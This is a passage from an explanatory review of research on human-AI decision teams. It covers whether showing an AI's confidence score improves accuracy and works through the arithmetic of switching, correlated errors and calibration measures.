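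These experiments are too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as a true gain of a point or two. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the law-school questions would extend about ten points either side of the estimate. For the single score on medical questions, it would run from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 3. In at least one other study, by Marusich and colleagues, participants did slightly better when they saw the AI's uncertainty.

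The ultrasound results warrant more caution because the study didn't randomise anything. Every clinician completed the session without scores before the sessions with them, and the later sessions also marked the suspected location of the tumour. Images with low scores are probably also harder, so clinicians might have agreed with the AI less on them even without seeing the scores.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores made clinicians rely too much on the AI and become less accurate. This conclusion appears to rest on a mistake in their results. They report a 1.5-point fall in accuracy for high scores as significant (p = .020) and an 8.7-point fall for low scores as not significant (p = .675). With those p values, the standard error for low scores would be more than thirty times that for high scores. If the p values are swapped, the standard errors are almost equal, as they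 are for the study's trust ratings. The significant fall would then be for the low-score images, which are likely to be harder anyway, and the evidence for over-reliance on high scores would disappear.

Expressing an AI's doubt in words may have similar effects to showing it as a number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. It also describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of the AI depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. If that is typical, people weigh a confidence score against what they have already concluded from watching the AI work.

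### Is beating the AI the right test?

In much of this evidence, the test of a team is whether it beats the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that this test is too narrow to be the only one.

One problem is that the test only compares the team's accuracy with that of the person and the AI alone. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time pass if together they reach 50%, even though their advice is still too inaccurate to use. A team that is right 98% of the time fails if the AI alone is right 98.5% of the time, and no team can pass if the AI is perfect. The test also requires knowing the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide what to do for a current patient. Overall accuracy may also improve while decisions get worse for some group of patients.

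Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the extra work that joint decisions can require. They imagine a forensic examiner who uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare recordings of robbers' phone calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so combining their judgments improves accuracy only slightly. But each extra round of checking takes scarce time and requires documentation that will hold up under cross-examination. The lab might reasonably decide that a gain of a fraction of a per cent doesn't justify delaying trials.

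They propose a measure of the net gain:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better partner, $c$ is the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose a team makes 3 fewer errors per hundred cases than the better partner but takes one extra minute per case. A hospital that requires at least 2 fewer errors for that minute would count a net gain of 1, while a busier hospital that requires 4 would count a net loss.

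Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence about whether a team is reliable, alongside training, monitoring and whether the AI is predicting the right thing. On their view, a patient is justified in accepting a decision if the process behind it is reliable, and a record of the team outperforming both the human and the AI working alone helps show that it is.

These are good objections to treating complementarity as the only goal, but they do little to justify displaying confidence scores. Designers display them so that people will follow good predictions and overrule bad ones, and if people do, accuracy should rise. Ferrario and colleagues themselves say that in prediction tasks an adequate output is primarily an accurate one. Bansal and colleagues make the practical argument that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if it improved decisions.

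The objections also concern the comparison with the AI alone. Comparing teams with and without the confidence score remains fair even where law or ethics requires a person to decide. In such settings, Vaccaro and colleagues consider the team's gain over the person alone a suitable measure, and a useful score should increase that gain too.

A confidence score could still be worth displaying for other reasons, since it might save time or prevent a few very serious errors without changing the average much. Researchers would have to measure those benefits, and the little evidence here on time is not encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people took, and the clinicians in the ultrasound study took longer when the score was low. A designer would want people to spend more time on doubtful cases, but under the net-gain formula that extra time counts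 against the score unless decisions improve.

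## Why a large change in reliance can move accuracy so little

Displaying a confidence score can change how often people follow an AI without improving their accuracy much. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which applies however well people understand the score.

### What a switch is worth

Take a task with two possible answers, and suppose that people keep their own answer whenever the AI shares it. The AI's advice can then change the outcome only where the two disagree, and in those cases exactly one of them is right. If people switch at the same rate $s$ whichever of them is right, then

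$$\text{team accuracy} = P(\text{both right}) + s \cdot P(\text{only AI right}) + (1 - s) \cdot P(\text{only person right})$$

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) splits team accuracy in the same way, into the cases where the human and the AI are both right and the team's success on the cases where they disagree.

If the switch rate changes by $\Delta s$, team accuracy changes by

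$$\Delta s \cdot \left[P(\text{only AI right}) - P(\text{only person right})\right]$$

The difference in brackets is just the AI's accuracy minus the person's, because the cases that both get right count equally towards each. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{person's accuracy} + s \cdot (\text{AI's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy})$$

When the AI is ten percentage points more accurate than the person, as in the income experiment, raising the switch rate uniformly by ten points adds one point of accuracy. A 30-point rise would be a large change in reliance but would add only three points. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, such a rise does not affect accuracy.

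When people switch to the AI's answer, some switches correct a mistake and others replace a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy depends on how many more there are of the first kind than the second. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) therefore treats the rate at which AI advice changes people's decisions as a measure of behaviour, not of benefit.

### An example with two confidence bands

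In this example with invented numbers, the AI's confidence score is high in half of the cases and low in the other half. In the high-confidence half, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%. In the low-confidence half, the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 55%. Their errors are independent within each half, which is a simplification because people and models often err on the same cases.

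Independence means that the chance of each combination comes from multiplying the separate chances:

| | High-confidence half | Low-confidence half |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% | 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% |
| Only AI right | 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% | 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% |
| Only person right | 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% | 0.40 × 0.55 = 22% |
| Both wrong | 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% | 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% |

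Overall, the AI alone is right (90 + 60) / 2 = 75% of the time and the person alone is right (75 + 55) / 2 = 65% of the time, the same rates as in the income experiment.

Suppose first that the person sees no score and switches in 60% of disagreements in both halves. (In the income experiment, too, people without the score switched at about the same rate at every confidence level.) In percentages, the team's accuracy is

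$$\text{high: } 67.5 + 0.6 \times 22.5 + 0.4 \times 7.5 = 84$$

$$\text{low: } 33 + 0.6 \times 27 + 0.4 \times 22 = 58$$

$$\text{overall: } \frac{84 + 58}{2} = 71$$

Now the person sees the score, and the switch rate rises to 80% in the high-confidence half and falls to 50% in the low-confidence half:

$$\text{high: } 67.5 + 0.8 \times 22.5 + 0.2 \times 7.5 = 87$$

$$\text{low: } 33 + 0.5 \times 27 + 0.5 \times 22 = 57.5$$

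$$\text{overall: } \frac{87 + 57.5}{2} = 72.25$$

The person used to ignore the AI's confidence and now switches far more often when it is high. Their trust is clearly better calibrated, but their accuracy has risen by just 1.25 points. An experiment the size of the income study would detect a gain that small only about 11% of the time, even if every decision were independent.

Most of the extra trust has no effect because the person and the AI already agree on 70% of the high-confidence cases. Raising the switch rate by 20 points therefore changes only 6 decisions in every 100 of these cases, correcting 4.5 wrong answers and making 1.5 correct answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues partly explain their result this way, noting that disagreements were already rare where the score made people more trusting.

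In the low-confidence half, the person's new caution lowers accuracy by half a point, because the AI is still right more often than the person there. Someone who trusted the AI more when its confidence was high, but not less when it was low, would reach 72.5% accuracy, slightly higher than someone who adjusted in both cases.

The score also covers more cases than the ones the person has to decide. A score of 90% means the AI is right in 90% of all cases with that score, including the many where the person agrees with it. When they disagree, the AI in this example is right only 22.5 / 30 = 75% of the time. Across the ten real datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right 77% of the time overall but only about 62% of the time when the person disagreed.

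### When a score can change the best decision

Information helps a decision-maker only if it can change what they should do. Decision analysts measure this benefit by the value of information, usually defined as the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer from 1959 for this definition.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a signal $V$ as

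$$IV(V) = R(V) - R(\varnothing)$$

Here $R(V)$ is the expected payoff of someone who makes the best possible use of the signal, and $R(\varnothing)$ is the payoff of the best single action for someone without it. They illustrate the set-up with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. The loss is 100 for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so carrying the umbrella is best whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that is always either 40% or 90% is therefore worthless for this decision, even if it is perfectly calibrated, because carrying the umbrella is best either way. A forecast that sometimes dropped to 10% would be useful, because on those days the expected loss is 10 for leaving the umbrella at home and 45 for carrying it.

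The confidence score in the two-band example is like the first forecast. The AI is more accurate than the person in both bands, so the best policy based on the score alone is to follow the AI every time. That gives 75% accuracy with or without the score, so the score's decision value is zero.

The same holds whenever the AI is at least as accurate as the person in every confidence band, however well calibrated the score is. A more informative score could help only by identifying a group of cases in which the AI is less accurate than the person. In a two-answer task, even this help is limited, because the AI's calibrated score never falls below 50%. Li and Steyvers analyze the extreme case of a person who is only guessing. That person should always follow the AI, so the quality of its score does not affect the result.

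In the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, although the gap was smaller where the AI was unsure. The best way to use the confidence score alone therefore seems to have been to follow every prediction, which would have matched the AI's accuracy of 75%.

A confidence score with no decision value can still improve decisions if it leads people to follow an AI they should have been following anyway. The 1.25-point gain came from this effect. Advice to accept every prediction would help more if people took it, since it would raise their accuracy from 71% to 75%.

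Things change if the person is better than the AI at the cases the AI finds doubtful, perhaps because they know something the model does not. Suppose that the person's accuracy in the low-confidence half is 70% instead of 55%, and leave everything else alone. The AI is still the better of the two overall, by 75% to 72.5%. But the best policy is now to follow the AI when its score is high and keep one's own answer when it is low:

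$$\frac{90 + 70}{2} = 80\%$$

The score is now worth five points to someone who uses it perfectly. It also does more for the imperfect user from before:

| Policy | Person 55% right when the AI is unsure | Person 70% right when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in 60% of disagreements throughout | 71% | 74% |
| Switch in 80% when the score is high, 50% when low | 72.25% | 76% |
| Always follow the AI | 75% | 75% |
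| Best policy based on the score | 75% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the same change in reliance raises accuracy by two points instead of 1.25 and makes the team more accurate than the AI. The display and the person's response to it are the same in both columns, so measuring only reliance in an experiment would not reveal the difference.

### When the AI is far ahead

Some early evidence seemed to show that more trust produces much better decisions. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), the earlier study of deceptive reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, asked online workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes. The AI was right 87% of the time, compared with 51.1% for unaided people, which is close to chance.

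Different groups of 80 people saw different amounts of help. The last column below is an estimate of how often each group switched, based on the simplified formula and assuming they switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Lai and Tan did not ask for a first answer, so they could not measure switching directly.

| What people saw | Team accuracy | Implied switch rate |
|---|---|---|
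| The AI's answer | 61.9% | 30% |
| Answer and similar example reviews | 69.7% | 52% |
| Answer and highlighted key words | 72.5% | 60% |
| Answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 65% |

(The estimates look reasonable. People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews, which implies a switch rate of about 57% if their errors were independent of the AI's.)

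The AI was 36 points more accurate than its users, so every 10-point rise in the switch rate added about 3.6 points of accuracy, compared with one point in the income task. With a gap that large, almost anything that makes people trust the AI more will make them more accurate. Highlighting words at random made people follow the AI more. People were even more accurate when told that the AI was right only about 50% of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy.

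People didn't need to know which predictions to trust for their accuracy to improve. They followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed the AI's answer, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Zhang and colleagues point out that the aids made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which improved accuracy because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

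If people are equally likely to switch to the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, team accuracy is a weighted average of the person's accuracy and the AI's. Increasing trust in this indiscriminate way can therefore raise team accuracy to at most 87%, the accuracy of the AI alone, when people accept all the AI's advice.

Higher accuracy would have required people to overrule the AI when it was wrong and they were right, which was rare. If errors were independent, only the person was right on about 6.6% of reviews and only the AI was right on about 42.5%, so overruling the AI on a random disagreement would have been correct about one time in seven. In a 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that even an ideal decision-maker, choosing case by case between the person's answer and the AI's, would do only marginally better than one who always followed the AI. They concluded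 that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

A strong AI may also discourage people from making the few corrections they could. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, report signs of this in seven clinical case studies and call it a "dominance trap".

### Overruling the AI in the right cases

To beat the AI, people have to switch more readily when it is right than when it is wrong. The formula then needs two switch rates, $s_A$ for disagreements in which the AI is right and $s_P$ for those in which the person is right. The team is more accurate than the AI if

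$$(1 - s_P) \cdot P(\text{only person right}) > (1 - s_A) \cdot P(\text{only AI right})$$

The left-hand side is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules the AI (what Campagner and colleagues call corrective overriding), and the right-hand side is the share in which the person wrongly overrules it (detrimental overriding).

In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people replaced a wrong AI answer with a correct one in about 10.4 of every hundred cases, and a correct AI answer with a wrong one in about 13.9. The team was therefore about 3.5 points less accurate than the AI alone, at roughly 73.5% against 77%.

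People in those datasets switched more readily when the AI was right. If they had switched as often overall but regardless of whether the advice was good, they would have scored about 71.3%, so their selectivity added around two points. That gain didn't make up for all the good advice they rejected.

When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, joint accuracy depends nearly entirely on selectivity. On the law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, the two were only two points apart, so by the simplified formula even a large indiscriminate change in the switch rate would barely affect accuracy. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who switched equally often but always in the most promising cases. Participants lost little by switching somewhat too often, but a lot by switching on the wrong questions. The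 main analysis probably overestimates the second loss, because its ideal decision-maker could learn from the answers to the questions it was deciding, but a more cautious version supported the same conclusion.

### What the person's own confidence can add

The argument for always following an AI that is more accurate than the person in every confidence band assumes that the person knows nothing about a case beyond the AI's confidence score. But people are surer of some answers than others, and they may be able to use their own confidence to identify cases where they should overrule the AI, even within a single band. Li and Steyvers include this in the fuller version of their model, where the person's confidence varies from case to case.

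Go back to the low-confidence half of the original example, where the person is right 55% of the time and the AI 60%. Suppose the person feels sure of their answer in a quarter of these cases and is right in 70% of them, but is only guessing in the rest. Their average is still 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55%. If the AI is right 60% of the time in both groups, the person should keep the answers they feel sure of and take the AI's otherwise:

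$$0.25 \times 70 + 0.75 \times 60 = 62.5\%$$

If the AI is 90% accurate in the high-confidence half, the team reaches 76.25% and beats the AI, even though the AI is more accurate than the person on average in each half. The confidence score also becomes useful, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth keeping over a 60% prediction but not over a 90% one.

The score could therefore still have helped people in the income experiment, even though they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, depending on how accurate they were when they felt sure. Li and Steyvers assume that people's confidence matches their real chance of being right, and the benefit disappears if it doesn't. If the person in the example were right in only 55% of the cases they felt sure about, keeping those answers would lower the team's accuracy to about 74.4%, slightly worse than following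 the AI every time.

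## When people and models find the same cases hard

A person's own confidence can help them correct an AI, but only if they are sometimes sure and right where the AI is unsure. Often, people and models are unsure about the same cases and tend to err on them. Zhang and colleagues give this shared difficulty as the main explanation for why accuracy did not improve in the income experiment.

### Why a warning may not help

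Some cases are hard because evidence is missing or points both ways. One profile in the income experiment described a 50-year-old man in an executive job. About half of the people with that kind of job earned more than $50,000, but only about two in ten of those with his level of education did. The screen didn't show details that could have settled whether he earned that much, such as his exact job title or the size of his firm. Without them, low confidence is justified whether a person or a model makes the prediction.

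A low score is then a cue for the person to use their own judgement on a case where it is little better than a guess. High scores tend to appear on easy cases, such as a 19-year-old who works part-time, where the person has probably already given the same answer.

The income results fit this account, since participants also struggled with the cases that were hard for the model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall, but in the lowest confidence band it fell below even the AI's expected 55%.

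But Zhang and colleagues had expected teams to beat the AI where its confidence was low, and they proposed shared difficulty as an explanation only when that didn't happen. They also barely varied the overlap between the cases people and the AI found hard, since hiding marital status from the AI lowered its accuracy on ordinary cases by only one point.

The design may even have made the overlap unusually large. Participants saw a figure beside each attribute showing how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. The researchers added these figures to make up for participants' lack of expertise, but calculated them from the model's training data, so the people and the model were partly learning from the same source.

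### Shared doubts, shared errors and a weaker partner

A human-AI team may do no better than its AI alone because the person and the AI tend to be confident on the same cases, because they tend to make errors on the same cases, or because the person is less accurate on average. These causes are easy to confuse.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right 95% of the time on an easy half of the cases and 55% of the time on a hard half. Their confidence rises and falls together, but within each half their errors are independent. The AI's confidence score separates the two halves perfectly, yet it can't improve any decision because the person is exactly as accurate as the AI in both.

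When a person and an AI doubt the same cases, they also make some of the same errors. In this example, both are wrong on 10.25% of all cases. If each were wrong on a random 25% instead, both would be wrong on only 6.25%. The overlap can be even larger if the same thing misleads both. For example, a fake hotel review full of convincing detail might fool both the reader and the model. They would then agree on the wrong answer, so no disagreement would prompt a second look.

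People can have little to add when the AI is much more accurate than they are on average, as it was with the deceptive reviews, even if they and the AI find different cases hard.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a formula that separates the effect of overlap from that of average accuracy:

$$P(\text{only person right}) = P(\text{person right}) \cdot P(\text{AI wrong}) - C_{\text{err}}$$

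$$C_{\text{err}} = P(\text{both wrong}) - P(\text{person wrong}) \cdot P(\text{AI wrong})$$

The product $P(\text{person right}) \cdot P(\text{AI wrong})$ depends only on how accurate the person and the AI each are. The excess joint error, $C_{\text{err}}$, measures how much more often they fail together than they would if their errors were independent. In the example with two halves, it is 4 percentage points, which lowers the share of cases that only the person gets right from 18.75% to 14.75%.

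### A model of two correlated judges

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much two judges can gain from each other when their judgements overlap. They had 145 people sort 4,800 noisy images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, each trained to several levels of skill, sorted the same images.

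In their model, the person and the machine each have a hidden ("latent") score for every label, such as "bear" or "boat", on every image. Scores for the true label come from a normal distribution with average $a_H$ for the person and $a_M$ for the machine, and scores for wrong labels come from one with a lower average. The person's and the machine's scores for the same label have correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is high and the machine has an unusually high score for "bear" on an image, the person usually will too, whether or not the image shows a bear.

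The machine's hidden scores become its probabilities for all 16 labels. The person usually picks the label with their highest hidden score, and that score determines how confident they say they are. Steyvers and colleagues estimated $\rho$ from the observed answers and confidence.

With $L$ possible labels, the accuracy of the best combination of the two is

$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{L-1}\, \phi(x - r)\, dx$$

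Here $\phi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from it falls below $x$. The quantity $r$ is the strength of the combined evidence, meaning how far the true label's combined score stands above the others relative to the noise. If the true label scores $x$, $\Phi(x)^{L-1}$ is the chance that all $L-1$ wrong labels score lower. The integral averages this chance over the true label's possible scores.

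If the wrong labels' average is zero and both judges have the same noise $\sigma$, then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\, a_H a_M}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

For two equally good judges with average $a$, this simplifies to

$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Adding the scores of two equally good judges doubles the signal but less than doubles the noise, because their errors partly cancel out. The exception is when their errors are perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$), since the noise then doubles too and the second judge adds nothing.

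With only two possible answers, the accuracy is $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$. If two judges are each right 76% of the time alone, their individual accuracy is $\Phi(0.706)$. At a correlation of 0.4, the square root is $\sqrt{2/1.4} = 1.195$, so their combined accuracy is $\Phi(0.706 \times 1.195) = \Phi(0.844)$, or about 80%. The table gives results for other correlations and for a pair whose accuracies match those in the income experiment.

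| Correlation | Both right 76% alone | Person 65%, AI 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 78.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.1% | 75.4% |
| 0.7 | 77.8% | 75.3% |
| 0.9 | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The last figure looks like a mistake but isn't. Higher correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while

$$\min\left(\frac{a_M}{a_H}, \frac{a_H}{a_M}\right) > \rho$$

For judges who are right 65% and 75% of the time, the smaller ratio is about 0.57. At that correlation, the best combination ignores the weaker judge and is as accurate as the stronger one alone. Above it, the weaker judge's score is mainly useful for estimating the noise that the two share, and the formula subtracts that noise by giving the score a negative weight. A statistician can do this, but a person seems unlikely to treat their own hunch as evidence for the opposite answer.

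Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. At least four of the five classifiers misclassified some images that all six people identified confidently, and the reverse also happened. A machine's second opinion is therefore more independent than another person's, though far from fully independent.

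Nobody measured the correlation for guessing incomes, but if it were also 0.4, even an ideal combination of person and AI would have beaten the AI alone by less than half a point. Moderate overlap and a moderate gap in accuracy can together remove nearly all of the possible gain.

The gain was larger in the image task. At the highest level of noise, the combination was right 74.8% of the time with the machines' confidence scores and 70.1% without them. At the lowest level, the figures were 93.3% and 91.1%. The scores clearly made the formula more accurate, despite the overlap.

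These results do not carry over directly to a person who sees advice on a screen, because a formula fitted to images with known answers did all the combining. Steyvers and colleagues also use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, to mean that a human-machine pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This comparison is a fair way to check that the gain comes from mixing and not just from having two opinions, but it doesn't test whether a person with an AI beats that AI alone.

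Mixed pairs passed this test only when the person and the AI were about equally accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory: the more the AI's information duplicates the person's, the narrower the range of AI ability at which the team can beat either one alone. The paper leaves measuring that duplication to future work.

### Do people and language models make the same mistakes?

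Two recent studies have measured the overlap between the questions that people and language models find hard. Shi and colleagues collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. Both studies combined several people's answers to each question by vote.

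The last column below shows how often only the people would have been right if their errors had been independent of the AI's.

| Study and AI | People right | AI right | Only people right | Only people right, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 63.4% | 13.2% | 22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | 8.9% | 15.5% |

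In all three comparisons, the overlap between human and AI errors removed roughly two-fifths of the cases in which people could have corrected the AI. GPT-5-mini's lead in accuracy over people removed about as many cases as the overlap did. If people had been as accurate as that model, and their errors had been independent of its errors, only they would have been right in about 21% of cases. The accuracy gap lowered this share by about 6 percentage points, and the overlap lowered it by nearly 7.

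Shi and colleagues found the same ordering as in the image study. Errors correlated at 0.41 between a person and a model, and at 0.60 between the two models. These correlations are between right and wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with those between hidden scores. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall.

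How much people's errors overlap with a model's depends heavily on the task. Shi and colleagues' accuracies for individual datasets imply that people's errors correlate with Sonnet's at about 0.57 on the robot tasks, but only about 0.18 when guessing which of two chatbot replies someone preferred. A single figure for people and AI would hide this difference.

The shared-difficulty explanation also requires people to do badly on the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions from each dataset on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly and people answered 28.4% correctly, far below people's usual accuracy. The puzzles that people found hard anyway made up a larger share of this set, but by a rough calculation that explains only about four percentage points of the drop.

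Handing these doubtful questions to people would therefore have made the results worse. Yet someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would have got 53.3% right. Even on questions that were hard for both, people and the model often failed on different ones, but it was difficult to know which to believe on a given question.

People are sometimes more accurate than a model on questions where the model's confidence is low. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and looked at the questions on which at most three answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on such questions about cultural knowledge, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17. A warning that Sonnet's confidence was low would therefore have been useful on the cultural questions and harmful on the puzzles, though the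 counts are small.

All these measurements come from people who hadn't seen the AI's answer. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people who first saw three candidate answers from it were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for unaided people. Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they had assigned people to these groups at random, so the advice may not have caused the difference. But if it did, the overlap in errors between two independent judges understates the overlap between an AI and the people it advises.

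Studies that use broader measures of difficulty find a weaker and less consistent link:

- *RIDE* (2025) compared the rated difficulty of 2,000 maths problems with the accuracy of 35 models and found a rank correlation of −0.52. Models tended to do worse on the problems that people consider harder, but there were many exceptions.
- *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. This compares whole tasks, so it can't show whether people and models fail on the same items.
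- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation in most datasets between what language models find hard and human-based measures of difficulty.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that short-answer questions on which human markers disagree are not reliably the ones that language models mark badly.

These results are compatible with the direct measurements, because a difficulty rating does not measure whether a person gets a particular question wrong. They are a good reason not to assume strong shared difficulty on a task where nobody has measured it.

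It isn't clear whether the overlap will grow as models improve. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that larger models rank sentences by difficulty more like people do. But *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. People have little to add to a model like that mainly because it is so far ahead of them.

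### Experiments that change the overlap

Measurements like these show that people and models find the same cases hard, but not that teams would do better if they overlapped less. The successful teams studied by Bansal and colleagues are weak evidence that they would. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, the AI missed some cases that most people found easy and was right on some that most people got wrong. But the people and the AI were also similarly accurate on these tasks, which could explain the teams' success just as well.

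Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, directly varied how much a machine's errors overlapped with people's. To learn which cases people find hard, they first had 305 people predict whether a speed dater wanted a second date, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a face belonged to someone over 21. They then built artificial aids by taking the correct answers and flipping some of them. One kind erred only where people erred most, another only where people were most often right, and a third at random. Within each task, all three kinds were equally accurate.

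Another 596 people then answered, saw an aid's advice, and answered again. The last row of the table is an estimate from the average accuracies and disagreement rates.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Complementary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from the AI's | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Switch rate | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switches as a share of all cases | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Accuracy if people always chose the better answer | about 82% | about 91% | about 98% |

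Reducing the overlap raised the best possible accuracy by about 16 points, but people were only slightly more accurate with the complementary aids than with the human-like ones, and the difference was barely significant. People disagreed with the complementary aids more often but were less willing to switch to the aid's answer when they did. They also judged these aids to be about 6 points less accurate than the human-like ones, even though the two were equally accurate, probably because an aid that fails on cases most people find easy looks incompetent.

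The reluctance was partly sensible. According to the study's regression, people accepted about 36% of the complementary aids' opposing advice when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. For the human-like aids, the figures were about 47% and 34%. People therefore distinguished correct from wrong advice better with the complementary aids, but they still rejected nearly two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them.

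Steyvers and Kumar distinguish between teams that have no potential for complementarity and teams that fail to use the potential they have. The income experiment looks more like a lack of potential, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues created a lot of potential that went mostly unused. Steyvers and Kumar warn that people may not find an AI useful if its predictions are too unlike their own, but add that people can rely on an AI appropriately when they can easily see what it is good at. *You Complete Me* studied this kind of situation in online experiments where people identified objects with an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from completely overlapping with theirs to perfectly complementary.

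Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built aids without confidence scores, so their experiment can't show whether a score becomes more useful as overlap falls. It might, because a person who finds a case easy could safely ignore the AI's answer when its score is low. Testing this would require varying both the overlap and whether people see a score, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work.

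## Calibration and discrimination of a displayed score

A person who could correct some of an AI's mistakes still has to find them, and the confidence score is meant to help with that. How much it helps depends on its calibration and on how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Calibration is much easier to fix, but discrimination limits how much even a perfect user could gain from the score.

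### Measuring the two properties

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the AI's $N$ predictions into bins by confidence score, so that all scores between 70% and 80% share a bin, for example. Bin $k$ holds $n_k$ predictions with an average score of $\bar{c}_k$, and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of them is correct. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_k - \bar{c}_k\right|$$

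If the scores are ten percentage points too high in every bin, the ECE is ten percentage points. Manokhin warns that the choice of bins can change the ECE substantially (*The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, 2026).

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one correct prediction and one wrong prediction at random. The AUC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

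$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 means that the confidence score is no better than chance at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that every right prediction has a higher score than every wrong one. Li and Steyvers call the score's ability to separate right from wrong predictions metacognitive sensitivity. They point out that machine-learning papers usually report a different AUC, which measures whether positive cases (scans with a tumour, say) get higher predicted probabilities than negative ones.

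The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome $y$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{c}_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

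Here $\bar{y}$ is the AI's overall accuracy, and the decomposition is exact if all predictions in a bin have the same score. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when accuracy varies widely across scores. Uncertainty depends only on the AI's overall accuracy, so changing the scores does not affect it.

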